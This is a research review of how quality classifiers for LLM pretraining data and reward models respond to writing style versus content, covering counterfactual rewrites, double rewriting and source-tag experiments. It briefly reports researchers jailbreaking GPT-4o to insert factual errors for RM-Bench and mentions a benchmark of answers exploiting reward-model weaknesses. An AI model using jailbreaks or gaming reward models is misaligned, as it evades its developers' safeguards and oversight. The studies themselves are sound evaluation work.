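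In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) compared the *DataComp-LM* classifier with a quality classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron family on 462,494 documents in many languages. Their scores tended to move in opposite directions, with a rank correlation of −0.46. Part of this disagreement reflects language rather than quality. The *DataComp-LM* classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while the Nemotron classifier scored English sites higher. Both were trained on English text, so their scores for other languages mean little, and they should disagree less on English pages alone.

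Ostendorff also measured how far the scores depend on the website, using 3 million documents from 532,628 sites. The measure is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance in scores between sites and σ²_within is the variance among pages of the same site. It would be 1 if every page on a site had the same score, as with a pure source label, and 0 if knowing the site told one nothing about the page's score. Across ten classifiers it ranged from 0.43 to 0.62. So about half of the variation lies between sites, even though the classifiers read only the text. Sites differ in house style, subject and reliability, and the calculation can't tell which of these the scores reflect. The other half of the variation lies within sites, where a source label would miss it.

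### Separating the criteria

A single score makes it hard to tell which property of a text is responsible for a gain. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) therefore rated four properties separately. They showed pairs of texts to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and asked which had the more polished writing style, contained more facts and trivia, had more educational value, or required more prior expertise. A smaller model learned to rate texts from 250,000 such pairs for each criterion. If two texts have ratings s_A and s_B, the probability that GPT-3.5 picks B is 1 / (1 + exp(s_A − s_B)).

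They then rated a collection of 260 billion tokens, selected 30 billion by each criterion, and trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on each selection. They selected text in two ways, by taking only the highest-rated text and by sampling at random with weights proportional to exp(s / 2), which gave a text one standard deviation above another about 1.65 times its weight. A model trained on a plain random sample averaged 45.0 over ten tests, with a perplexity of 8.96 (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better).

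| Criterion | Change in average score, weighted sampling | Perplexity, weighted sampling | Change in average score, highest-rated text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | +1.8 | 8.91 | −4.7 |
| Facts and trivia | +1.3 | 8.91 | −3.6 |
| Required expertise | +1.1 | 8.93 | −2.3 |
| Writing style | +0.1 | 8.90 | −2.3 |

Selecting for style gave the lowest perplexity but almost no gain on the tests. The differences in perplexity are tiny, so style's first place means little, but style clearly did no worse than the other criteria. This weakens Brown and colleagues' evidence for GPT-3's filter, which was that the filter lowered prediction error on other text. A filter that selected for polished writing could lower that error without improving the model's answers to questions.

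The gain from selecting for educational value suggests that filters can pick up something more useful than polish. But the judge also gave high ratings to some documents that were about schools and universities without teaching anything. The criterion also included step-by-step reasoning and questions with answers, which are partly matters of form. These ratings can't show whether a plain page would score as highly as a polished one with the same content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested this by rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia.

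### Topics and formats

A filter can also raise benchmark scores by changing the mix of pages, for example by keeping more science and fewer shop listings. When Wettig and colleagues used educational value to select 10% of a separate collection of web pages, they kept 16% of the pages about research and universities but only 6% of those about women's fashion. They were also far more likely to keep pages by postdoctoral researchers than pages by hairstylists. Some of this is reasonable for a filter meant to find educational text, but a model trained on the selected pages could improve because they cover more suitable subjects, even if the filter doesn't separate good pages on a subject from bad ones.

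*Organize the Web* (2025) separates the effect of the mix of pages from the effect of choosing individual pages. Its tool, WebOrganizer, labels each page in a 200-billion-token collection by topic and format (the kind of page it is). The researchers then changed the proportions of topics and formats to improve performance on benchmark tasks. Both contributed, and the gains added to those from a quality filter. This suggests that the mix a filter produces by accident is not the best available, and that scoring individual documents helps even when the mix is good.

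A developer can measure how much of a filter's benefit comes from its mix of topics and formats by drawing random pages in the same proportions as the filter's selection and training a second model on them. If the second model outperforms one trained on ordinary web text, the gain must come from the mix, because nobody has judged the individual pages. The rest of the filter's gain must come from its choices within each category, which could still be choices of style. *QuRating* includes a limited control of this kind. Wettig and colleagues took the same proportion of text from each of their collection's sources, so the 1.8-point gain can't have come from using more Wikipedia and less code. The gain could still have come from a change of topics within the web pages, which made up most of the collection.

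### How much text should a filter discard?

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao tested how the strictness of a filter like GPT-3's affects training data. He made six training sets, discarding between 41% and 93% of the web text, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. Every set contained 40 gigabytes, so stricter filtering required more raw text. As filtering became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell. The most heavily filtered set was almost never the best for any task, and GPT-3's own filter had discarded more than any of the six.

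Gao attributed the decline to Goodhart's law. A mild filter removes pages that are bad by almost any standard, but a strict one has to choose among decent pages, and its choices depend more on resemblance to WebText than on quality. To test this, he estimated how much of each training set resembled books. If the filter were selecting for quality in general, this share should have grown as it removed junk, which looks nothing like a book. The share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of the text, and then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gao measured resemblance to books with a classifier that separates books from WebText, so a set that becomes more like WebText will almost automatically score as less like books. But the loss of book-like text came shortly before the decline on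 LAMBADA, a test built from passages in novels, as expected if his explanation is correct.

*QuRating* reports that selecting only the highest-rated text, about 12% of the collection, gave worse average scores than random sampling under all four criteria, including the one that helped most under weighted sampling. Wettig and colleagues think the top-rated documents cover too little of the variety in ordinary text.

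Later filters have still done well at similar or stricter settings. Li and colleagues got their best results by keeping the top 10%, and Nait Saada and colleagues got their reported 53.8% accuracy by keeping 1%. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. Nait Saada and colleagues relied mostly on science questions, and their filters selected text increasingly close to such benchmarks, whereas Gao's tasks also included predicting words in novels. When Nait Saada and colleagues varied the model size and the amount of training, the best fraction to keep changed, but without a clear trend once they allowed for noise. Mizrahi and colleagues did find a pattern in a 2025 study that selected text for its closeness to the benchmarks, but Nait Saada and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from extrapolation in that study.

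The length of the training run matters too. Su and colleagues point out that FineWeb-Edu and the *DataComp-LM* dataset each discard about 90% of the text, and that around 80% of what remains is near-duplicates. A developer who trains on 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat the same documents many times, and earlier research found diminishing returns after about four passes. Su and colleagues built a dataset with four times as much unique web text as *DataComp-LM*'s, plus machine-rephrased versions of some pages. After 1 trillion tokens of training, the two datasets produced almost the same score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (53.0 and 53.4). In a run of 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from the new dataset, their model scored 70.3, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size and training length. The two models differed in much more than filtering,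 so the 5-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of discarding less.

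## How can one test whether a classifier responds to content or to register?

Pages in a web crawl differ in style, topic and accuracy at once, so a classifier that gives encyclopedia articles high scores may be responding to good explanations or just to formal prose. An experimenter can tell which by writing several versions of the same document and changing one property at a time.

### The two-by-two test

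The simplest complete test uses four versions of each document, a true one and a corrupted one in both an expert and a plain register. For a document about wings, the true expert version might read "Flow over the upper surface reaches the trailing edge before the flow beneath it," and the true plain version "The top air gets to the back first." In the two false versions, both streams arrive together. These are counterfactual rewrites, which change one property of the text and keep the rest the same as far as possible.

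Suppose a classifier that scores text from 0 to 5 gives the four versions these invented scores:

| | True | False | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert register | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Plain register | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 1.4 | 1.3 | |

The style effect, the average gain from using the expert register, is (1.4 + 1.3) / 2 = 1.35. The content effect, the average gain from being true, is (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25. The interaction is the difference between the two content gains, 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the error lowers this classifier's score slightly more when the text sounds expert.

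A reversal occurs when the expert falsehood outscores the plain truth, as it does here by 3.1 − 2.0 = 1.1 points. That gap always equals the style effect minus the content effect (1.35 − 0.25), so a document shows a reversal exactly when style affects its score more than truth does. If the developer's filter keeps everything that scores 3 or more, it accepts the expert falsehood and rejects the plain truth.

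The reversal rate is the share of documents for which this happens, and average scores don't determine it. An average gap of 1.1 points could mean that every document reverses, or that half have a gap of 3.2 and the other half a gap of −1.0, which gives a reversal rate of 50%. With 400 documents, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about five percentage points.

The interaction between style and content depends on the scale of the scores. For the ideal source classifier described earlier, correctness raised the score from 0.60 to 0.92 among formal texts but only from 0.02 to 0.13 among informal ones. The interaction appears large on this scale but is zero when the scores are converted to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). The style and content effects are then the logarithms of the two odds ratios, 81 and 8.1. The reversal rate is the same on both scales because it uses only the order of the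 scores.

All of these measures also depend on how much the experimenter changes. A classifier's score may stay the same when one phrase is wrong or the tone is slightly formal, but change when every claim on the page is false or the text fully imitates Wikipedia. To predict how a filter will behave, the experimenter should copy the difference in register between the real sources and insert the kind of error that the filter is supposed to catch. The error must also come early enough in the text to be included in the classifier's input.

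### Rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran the style half of this test on 100,000 random documents from FineWeb, the web corpus behind FineWeb-Edu. They had the language model Qwen2.5 72B rewrite each document in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's own classifier and the two that Su and colleagues had trained on language-model scores. All three use the same embedding model, which reads at most 512 tokens.

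| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, Wikipedia style | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral labels | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron labels | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

The researchers also measured the share of documents that scored 2 or lower before rewriting and passed a threshold of 3 afterwards. It was over 7% for the classifier with Mixtral labels, 6% for FineWeb-Edu and 5% for the one with Nemotron labels. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, which doesn't match the body. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps only about a tenth of the text. FineWeb-Edu's scores rose the least on average, but at a stricter threshold of 4 it still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages, and the researchers judged it the worst of the three at keeping such pages out.

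The effects on individual pages varied widely around the average rise. A customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea went from a FineWeb-Edu score of 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewrite changed "I" to "a user" and added a heading. A post inviting readers to reply with a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. A classroom exercise on binary code, which already scored 4.17, fell by 0.02.

In a second experiment, the researchers sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas and sampled 20,000 from each. Wikipedia style raised the average FineWeb-Edu score in all 26, so the effect isn't limited to subjects that already suit an encyclopedia.

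Some of the rise may be deserved, because presentation is part of the scoring prompt behind FineWeb-Edu. A page can get its second point even if its material is disorganised and its writing incoherent, but the fourth point requires a clear and consistent style. Web pages also contain clutter, such as advertisements and stray fragments, which a rewrite can tidy up. On the page about binary code, the rewriting model turned a loose list of thanks for images into a short "Credits" section. This didn't help that page's score, but similar tidying could account for part of the average rise, and a tidier page may well be better training text.

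The human ratings described earlier averaged 0.77 points below the language model annotator's, but part of that gap could come from the sampling, so it doesn't establish how much of the rise was deserved. The researchers chose 100 documents with large score changes, and sampled them so that the annotator's scores were spread evenly across the scale. This brought in many more high-scoring pages than a random sample would, and pages that a noisy annotator scores highly are more likely to be overrated.

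The experiment also covers only half of the two-by-two test, because it didn't include texts with falsified content. It shows that these classifiers respond to changes in presentation, but it doesn't measure the content effect or the reversal rate. A classifier could raise a text's score by 0.30 points for Wikipedia style and still lower it by two points for a serious error.

Even so, the result matters when researchers use one of these classifiers to check another measure of quality. *It's All Training* (2026) describes training language models entirely on machine-generated text and reports high quality scores for its corpus from an annotator called Propella-1. To check that these scores did not merely reflect a preference for encyclopedic style, the researchers used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to score 100 documents from each of six corpora. Their corpus had the highest mean score, 2.23.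 This is a weak check, because a second classifier can rule out a style confound only if it doesn't share it, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier also gives higher scores to encyclopedic style.

### Adding false versions

The closest experiment to the full design tests reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give higher-scoring ones. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. For general-knowledge questions, they used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training) to make it insert factual errors. Human annotators then checked that the correct answers were correct and that the incorrect ones contained the errors. The researchers checked mathematics answers against known solutions and code with automated tests.

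Each answer came in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. "Hard accuracy" is how often the reward model scores the correct answer higher when the wrong one has the more elaborate style. If ties are ignored, subtracting this figure from 100% gives a reversal rate. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, so it scored the more elaborate wrong answer higher in about 53% of these comparisons.

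One example shows how small a content effect can be. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

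But the 53% is not a pure measure of how often style outweighs truth, because the styles in this benchmark also differ in content. For the general-knowledge questions, the short correct answers average 40 tokens, the detailed correct ones 351, and the detailed wrong ones 406. The short answers leave out most of what the longer ones explain, so a reward model might prefer a long answer with one mistake because it contains more true and useful statements. The 53% also includes safety questions, where the worse answer may be a needless refusal instead of a false statement.

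Newer reward models may do better. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small second-generation Skywork model scored 80.3 out of 100 on the style category of RewardHackBench, a benchmark of answers that exploit reward models' weaknesses. The two benchmarks are too different to compare directly.

### What can go wrong with the rewrites

Most of these experiments use a language model to produce the versions, and any unrequested change it makes can look like an effect of style. The main problem for a two-by-two test is that models correct errors when they rewrite. If the model is asked to put "both streams arrive together" into plain English, it may also correct the physics. In the invented example, the plain "false" version would then be true and score 2.0 instead of 1.8. The measured content effect would fall from 0.25 to 0.15, and the interaction would rise from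 0.1 to 0.3, although the classifier hadn't changed.

Rewriting models also drop and add facts. The tea reviewer had made the tea "yesterday" and steeped it three times, and the Wikipedia-style version put all three steepings on a single day. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes larger additions when it expands a sentence on the benefits of exercise to illustrate a response that is merely longer. The longer version recommends at least 30 minutes a day, names jogging and cycling, and mentions cortisol. A classifier that prefers it might be responding to length or to the extra information.

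A third problem is that the rewriting model leaves its own patterns of wording and layout, which Mansour and Heckel's classifiers could detect. If a quality filter favours those patterns, it will score any rewrite above the original, whatever register the experimenter asked for.

Other failures are easier to spot, and an experimenter can catch them by reading a sample of the rewrites. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o often answered questions they had asked it to rewrite. When they asked for a more negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, one result was a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

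A checker who doesn't know the classifier's scores can catch less obvious changes by listing the claims in each version and comparing them. The checker should confirm that the intended error is still present and that no other claim has changed. It also helps to write the expert and plain versions first, then insert the error with the same small edit in both. The true versions should get an equally small edit that leaves the claim true, such as changing "before" to "ahead of", so that editing alone doesn't distinguish true from false.

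### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues dealt with the fingerprint by comparing two rewrites with each other instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. To measure the effect of register on a plain page y, an experimenter would:

1. Ask the model to rewrite y in expert register, which gives version A.
2. Ask the same model to rewrite A in plain register, which gives version B.
3. Score both and calculate s(A) − s(B).

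The original page's score isn't used. A and B have both been through the rewriting model, so both should show its habits and lack the original's typos and clutter. These unwanted changes affect both scores and cancel on average. For a page that starts in expert register, the order of the two rewrites is reversed.

Researchers used a language model's rewrites to measure how length affected a reward model's score. In one example, a sloppy forum comment on the history of shooting games scored 0.117 and a longer rewrite scored 0.155, which suggests that length added 0.038. But when the language model shortened its own rewrite, the score was still 0.147. Comparing the two rewrites puts the effect of length at only 0.007, so most of the apparent gain came from other changes, probably including the tidier writing. This is a single comment and the method relies on averages, but web pages rewritten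 in the style of Wikipedia could have gained points in the same way.

The researchers also tested the method by measuring whether starting a film review with a vowel affected a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o corrected the typos whenever it rewrote a review, so comparing originals with single rewrites made an opening vowel seem to lower the score, and this apparent effect grew as they added more typos. With double rewriting, the estimated effect stayed near zero.

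The method provably gives the right average under two assumptions. The first is that the model's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that each of these changes affects the score by the same amount in either version. Fixing a typo, for example, must change the score of expert prose by as much as it changes the score of plain prose. In symbols, the score must have the form R(W, Z) + R(ξ), where W is the property under study, Z is everything that rewriting leaves alone, and ξ is everything that it changes by accident.

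Register could easily violate the first assumption. A model may add qualifications and technical terms when it writes in expert register and drop them when it writes plainly. These changes affect the content in opposite directions, so they don't cancel. Double rewriting also doesn't restore an error that the model has corrected. If both rewrites of a false page are now true, the comparison between them is clean but doesn't show how the classifier treats false pages. Double rewriting therefore needs the same checks on claims as any other rewrite.

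The method would be cheap to add to the Wikipedia experiment, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite roughly 25,000 film reviews twice. If an encyclopedic rewrite of a page still scored much higher than a plain rewrite of the same page, clutter in the original could not explain the difference.

### How much should style matter?

Headings and lists can make a text easier to use, so a style effect isn't automatically a fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared models' choices with people's. They used double rewriting to produce pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For 100 pairs of each kind, they took the majority of three human judgments per pair. They tested four reward models and three general language models used as judges.

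They report two measures. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which its choice differs from the human majority's. A model can have the same skew rate as people and still have a high miscalibration rate. If a model prefers jargon in half of the pairs and people prefer it in the other half, both have a skew rate of 50%, but the miscalibration rate is 100%.

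The models chose answers with lists 89.5% of the time, the most extreme preference the researchers highlight. Yet the reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of these pairs, so people mostly liked the lists too. For jargon, the choices differed on more than half of the pairs. A developer who looked only at the size of the style effect would have worried most about lists, even though the models were closest to human judgment there.

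The jargon result is more relevant to classifiers trained to favour expert sources. In one example, "exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The researchers also examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, human annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This small imbalance fits the idea that a reward model can turn a weak association in its training data into a stronger preference.

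Agreement with people is an imperfect standard, because people can also mistake confident, technical prose for expertise. Since Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't include false versions, their results don't show how often a model would choose a false answer with jargon over a correct plain one. They later used similar pairs as training data to reduce these preferences.

### Testing an explanation in both directions

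A developer who sees citations in many of a filter's highest-scoring pages might conclude that the filter rewards citations. He et al. tested explanations of this kind for reward models. They trained a language model to compare two answers and name features that might explain why one had scored higher. They then added each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. They accepted an explanation only if adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

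Most explanations failed when tested by editing texts and scoring them again. For one reward model, edits in both directions moved the score as predicted 35.6% of the time for features named by GPT-4o, and 48.4% of the time for features named by the best specially trained model. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter would pass. So a plausible account of what a classifier rewards deserves little confidence until someone has tested it this way.

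One of the features that survived is what the researchers call "polished prestige style". For example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". This edit changes almost nothing but the register, so it isolates register better than most full-page rewrites do. The researchers identified the feature from 50 pairs of answers scored by a single reward model, so it is an example of a style preference, not an estimate of how common such preferences are.

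They also checked the quality of their edits. Their procedure first finds the exact words that express a feature, then instructs the rewriting model to change only those words if possible. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5-mini rated edits that removed a feature 9.3 on average, compared with 8.0 when the rewriting model had no such guidance. But GPT-5-mini had also written the edits. A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave averages of 9.2 and 8.4, but it comes from the same company and may miss the same flaws.

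The instructions also told the rewriting model to preserve errors, and at least one published example suggests that this can work. An answer to "Why can cattle fly?" mistakenly suggested that cattle have wings, and the mistake remained after the model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the beginning. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. In another example, the model was supposed to add an offer to clarify a question about waves, but it also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. Either change could have caused the score to rise by about 2.5 points.

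### Style-only baselines and paraphrases

One check that doesn't require counterfactual versions is a style-only baseline. The experimenter trains a simple classifier on features that carry little or no content, such as sentence length, and measures how well it predicts the labels. If it does well, a high score on the same labels is not evidence that a more capable classifier has understood the content. Kirichenko's classifier, which saw only the name of the platform, is an extreme example of such a baseline.

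*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used style-only baselines to check a benchmark of paired answers. In each pair, one answer meets a particular user's stated needs and the other avoids them, while both are supposed to be accurate and well written. One baseline used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measurements, including the number of tokens, average sentence length and punctuation density. The baselines picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time, depending on the subject area, compared with 50% for guessing.

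The researchers reasonably conclude that style alone can't reliably separate the answers, but the style baselines' 65% is not far below the reward models' scores. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored between 72% and 76%, many others scored in the 60s, and the weakest scored between 48% and 59%. A reward model's score of 65% on this benchmark is therefore little evidence that the model attends to a user's needs. It also isn't evidence that the model relies on style, because the baselines were trained on examples from the benchmark and the general-purpose reward models were not.

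Ma and colleagues also ran a paraphrase test, in which a language model reworded every answer while keeping its meaning. They then scored the new versions with six reward models. If the reward models had relied on particular phrases, their accuracy should have dropped, but it changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

This makes dependence on exact wording less likely, but it doesn't rule out a response to style. The same model paraphrased both answers in each pair, so an answer that was longer or more formal than the other may well have stayed so. Accuracy can also stay flat while many individual choices change, if equal numbers become right and wrong. The starting figures are also uncertain. One Skywork model has an accuracy of 62.0% before paraphrasing in this test, but its scores in the benchmark's main results average 68.5%, a gap about three times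 the largest change that the researchers attribute to paraphrasing.

A stronger test would retrain the style-only baselines on the paraphrased answers. If their accuracy fell to about 50% while the reward models' accuracy held up, the reward models could not be relying on the features that those baselines measure. Counting how many individual choices changed would also help. A quality filter has no pairs to choose between, so the equivalent is to count how many pages cross the threshold after a paraphrase that keeps their content.

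## When does a difference between sources teach reliability and not just voice?

A source label can help a model learn how a source writes or how reliable its claims are. Web text rarely separates the two, because reliable sources tend to have their own style. An experimenter can separate them by inventing sources that write identically and differ only in how often they are right. Their shared style then gives no evidence about which source wrote a text (an odds ratio of 1), so even a small difference in correctness is more informative.

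### Random tags on identical sentences

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used random strings to mark a reliable source and an unreliable one. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions, which state whom an alias stands for, and on questions and answers, which give facts about the person but use only the alias. Every definition starts with one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always fit the answers (xyz is Cleopatra, and xyz was a queen), while those with the unreliable tag never do.

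In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without questions or answers. Each definition had one of the two tags. They then asked about the new aliases without showing the tags. The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, although it had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The new definitions were all correct, so only the tag could have made the difference. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how much the model learned from later text. They describe the effect as small but significant, and it was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

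The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag marked correct definitions half the time, the tags made no difference, and the model relied more on definitions that fitted the answers. When the tags were 95% reliable, the model relied more on false definitions with the tag that usually marked correct ones than on correct definitions with the tag that usually marked false ones. So what a model learns about a source's reliability can override the evidence about a particular claim.

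When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This result is harder to explain, but it suggests that some of the effect may come from the model discounting the unreliable source instead of giving extra weight to the reliable one.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, also held style constant but varied how often facts recurred. They trained small models on invented biographies giving each person's birth date, university, employer and so on, and measured how many bits of this information a model stored per parameter. One-eighth of the training text described a limited set of people, each of whom appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths was "junk" biographies from the same generator, describing people drawn from a pool of 100 million, who appeared so rarely that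 the model learned almost nothing about them.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding junk to the training data cut the amount a model stored about the people in the useful biographies by up to a factor of 20, even though the model saw those people as often as before. When they put one special token at the start of every useful biography, the amount fell only by a factor of 2. With the token and 300 appearances per person instead of 100, models stored as much as those trained without junk at 100 appearances. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and point out that nobody told the model which source was worth learning from.

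The junk biographies were too rare to be worth memorising, but they weren't false. The token therefore marked text whose facts recur, and the model would treat a site that repeats a popular myth the same way.

### Sources that are right about the same things

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that something similar happens in natural text without tags. In this account, truthful sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can group these sources into a "truthful persona", infer from a prompt whether that persona is speaking, and answer accordingly.

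They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Training on truthful answers raised the share of truthful responses to other questions from 39% to 74% as scored by an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% as scored by the researchers. The test questions were factually unrelated to the training questions, so the model had not simply learned the answers. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions is an unlikely cause.

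A surface marker could still explain part of the gain. As the researchers note, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so untruthfulness generalized more clearly than truthfulness did.

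Joshi and colleagues then trained a small model on arithmetic written by invented agents. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they picked one at random to be "true". In one version, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each agent was right about only two of the four operators, with little overlap. The model also saw new agents use three of the operators and had to predict how they would use the fourth. In the first version, it correctly predicted that an agent who was right about three would be right about the fourth. In the second, it predicted that such an agent would be wrong, because the most similar agent in its training data had been wrong about that operator.

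Joshi and colleagues picked the true meanings at random, so only the pattern of agreement between agents distinguished true equations from false ones. A group that consistently shared the same errors would have formed just as good a persona. They could also read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activations, whichever agent was supposed to be writing. The model seems to have computed both and then output the one that suited the agent, which is closer to imitating a speaker than to believing one. They acknowledge that without knowing which features define the persona in real text, and whether those features are spurious, it is hard to say that models have learned truthfulness.

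### Web addresses in training data

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source tags on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. They didn't train the model to predict the domain names. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Each figure comes from a single training run.

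The gain did not depend on what the domain names meant. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average was again 56.7, and short topic labels written by a language model gave 56.6. So the model benefited from knowing which pages belonged together. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to prioritise useful sources, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, or may just have organised the text better, with no information about which groups were good. They didn't test which explanation was right.

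Gao and colleagues also supplied addresses when they tested the finished model without worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 60.9% after the address of the trivia site Fact Monster and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. It scored 54.7% with no address, so nearly all of the gap came from the gain with the trivia site's address. That address may have helped by signalling a quiz rather than a reliable source, since an invented address, factquizmaster.com, also helped with quiz questions.

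Later studies don't settle the matter. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that web addresses sped up training but that quality scores and labels for topic and format brought no clear benefit. If models gained from information about which pages are good, a quality score should have helped, though a score computed from the page may add little that the model can't infer from the text. Fan and colleagues also found that addresses improved test results only with longer prompts. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that the domain alone helps less than the full address, where the part after the domain usually indicates the topic. Gao and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two.

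To separate trust in a source from recognition of its voice, an experimenter has to change the source while keeping the claim and its wording fixed. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) does this for information in a prompt by presenting equally plausible but conflicting claims from different sources. A training version would insert invented facts, identically worded, under different web addresses and later ask about them without showing an address. A model that had learned only each site's voice should remember the facts from each address equally well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' second stage has this design, but their data was artificial, and the experiments with real addresses measured general test scores or the effect of showing an address.

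### A weak model's answers against a weaker one's

Source can also determine which of two answers is labelled better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) collected two answers to each of about 265,000 prompts, one from a 3-billion-parameter model and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. They always labelled the larger model's answer as better, without checking. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter student model on these pairs using preference tuning, which makes one answer more probable relative to another.

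The student's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the model that wrote the preferred answers averaged 57.5 and a smaller model from the same family averaged 45.8. That roughly matches the 63.0 the student reached with a standard dataset, for which much stronger models wrote the answers and GPT-4o graded them. In another run, the student gained 2.1 points even though the model that wrote the preferred answers scored 11.4 points below it.

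Training a student model to prefer one model's answers over another's can raise its accuracy even when training it to copy the preferred model lowers it. Copying a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered one student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76.0% to 70.3%. Training the student to prefer that model's answers over those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama raised accuracy to 81.5%. The direction of the difference matters, since reversing the preference labels in an experiment with another student turned a small gain into a loss.

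### The logistic-regression argument

Geng and colleagues explain the result with a simple mathematical case in which a student and two teachers are linear classifiers. Each classifier is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and so is the true rule, θ*. A classifier's accuracy increases with α, the cosine of the angle between its direction and θ*. This cosine is α_c for the better teacher, α_r for the worse one, and α₀ for the student.

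For each input x, the teachers give labels y_c and y_r, which are 0 or 1. Training moves the student by an amount proportional to (y_c − y_r)x. When the teachers agree, this is zero, so an error they both make has no effect. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves along

v = θ_c − θ_r,

where both directions have length 1. The component of v along θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive however bad both teachers are, as long as one is better.

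But v also has a component unrelated to θ*, which comes from the difference between the teachers' errors. If u is the student's own error (the part of its direction at right angles to θ*) and w is the corresponding part of v, the student starts to improve when

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀⟨u, w⟩.

The inner product ⟨u, w⟩ measures how much the difference between the teachers points towards mistakes the student already makes. Geng and colleagues assume that the teachers' errors point in random directions. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to each other, so the right-hand side is close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, they calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs would help if there were more than 2,000 dimensions.

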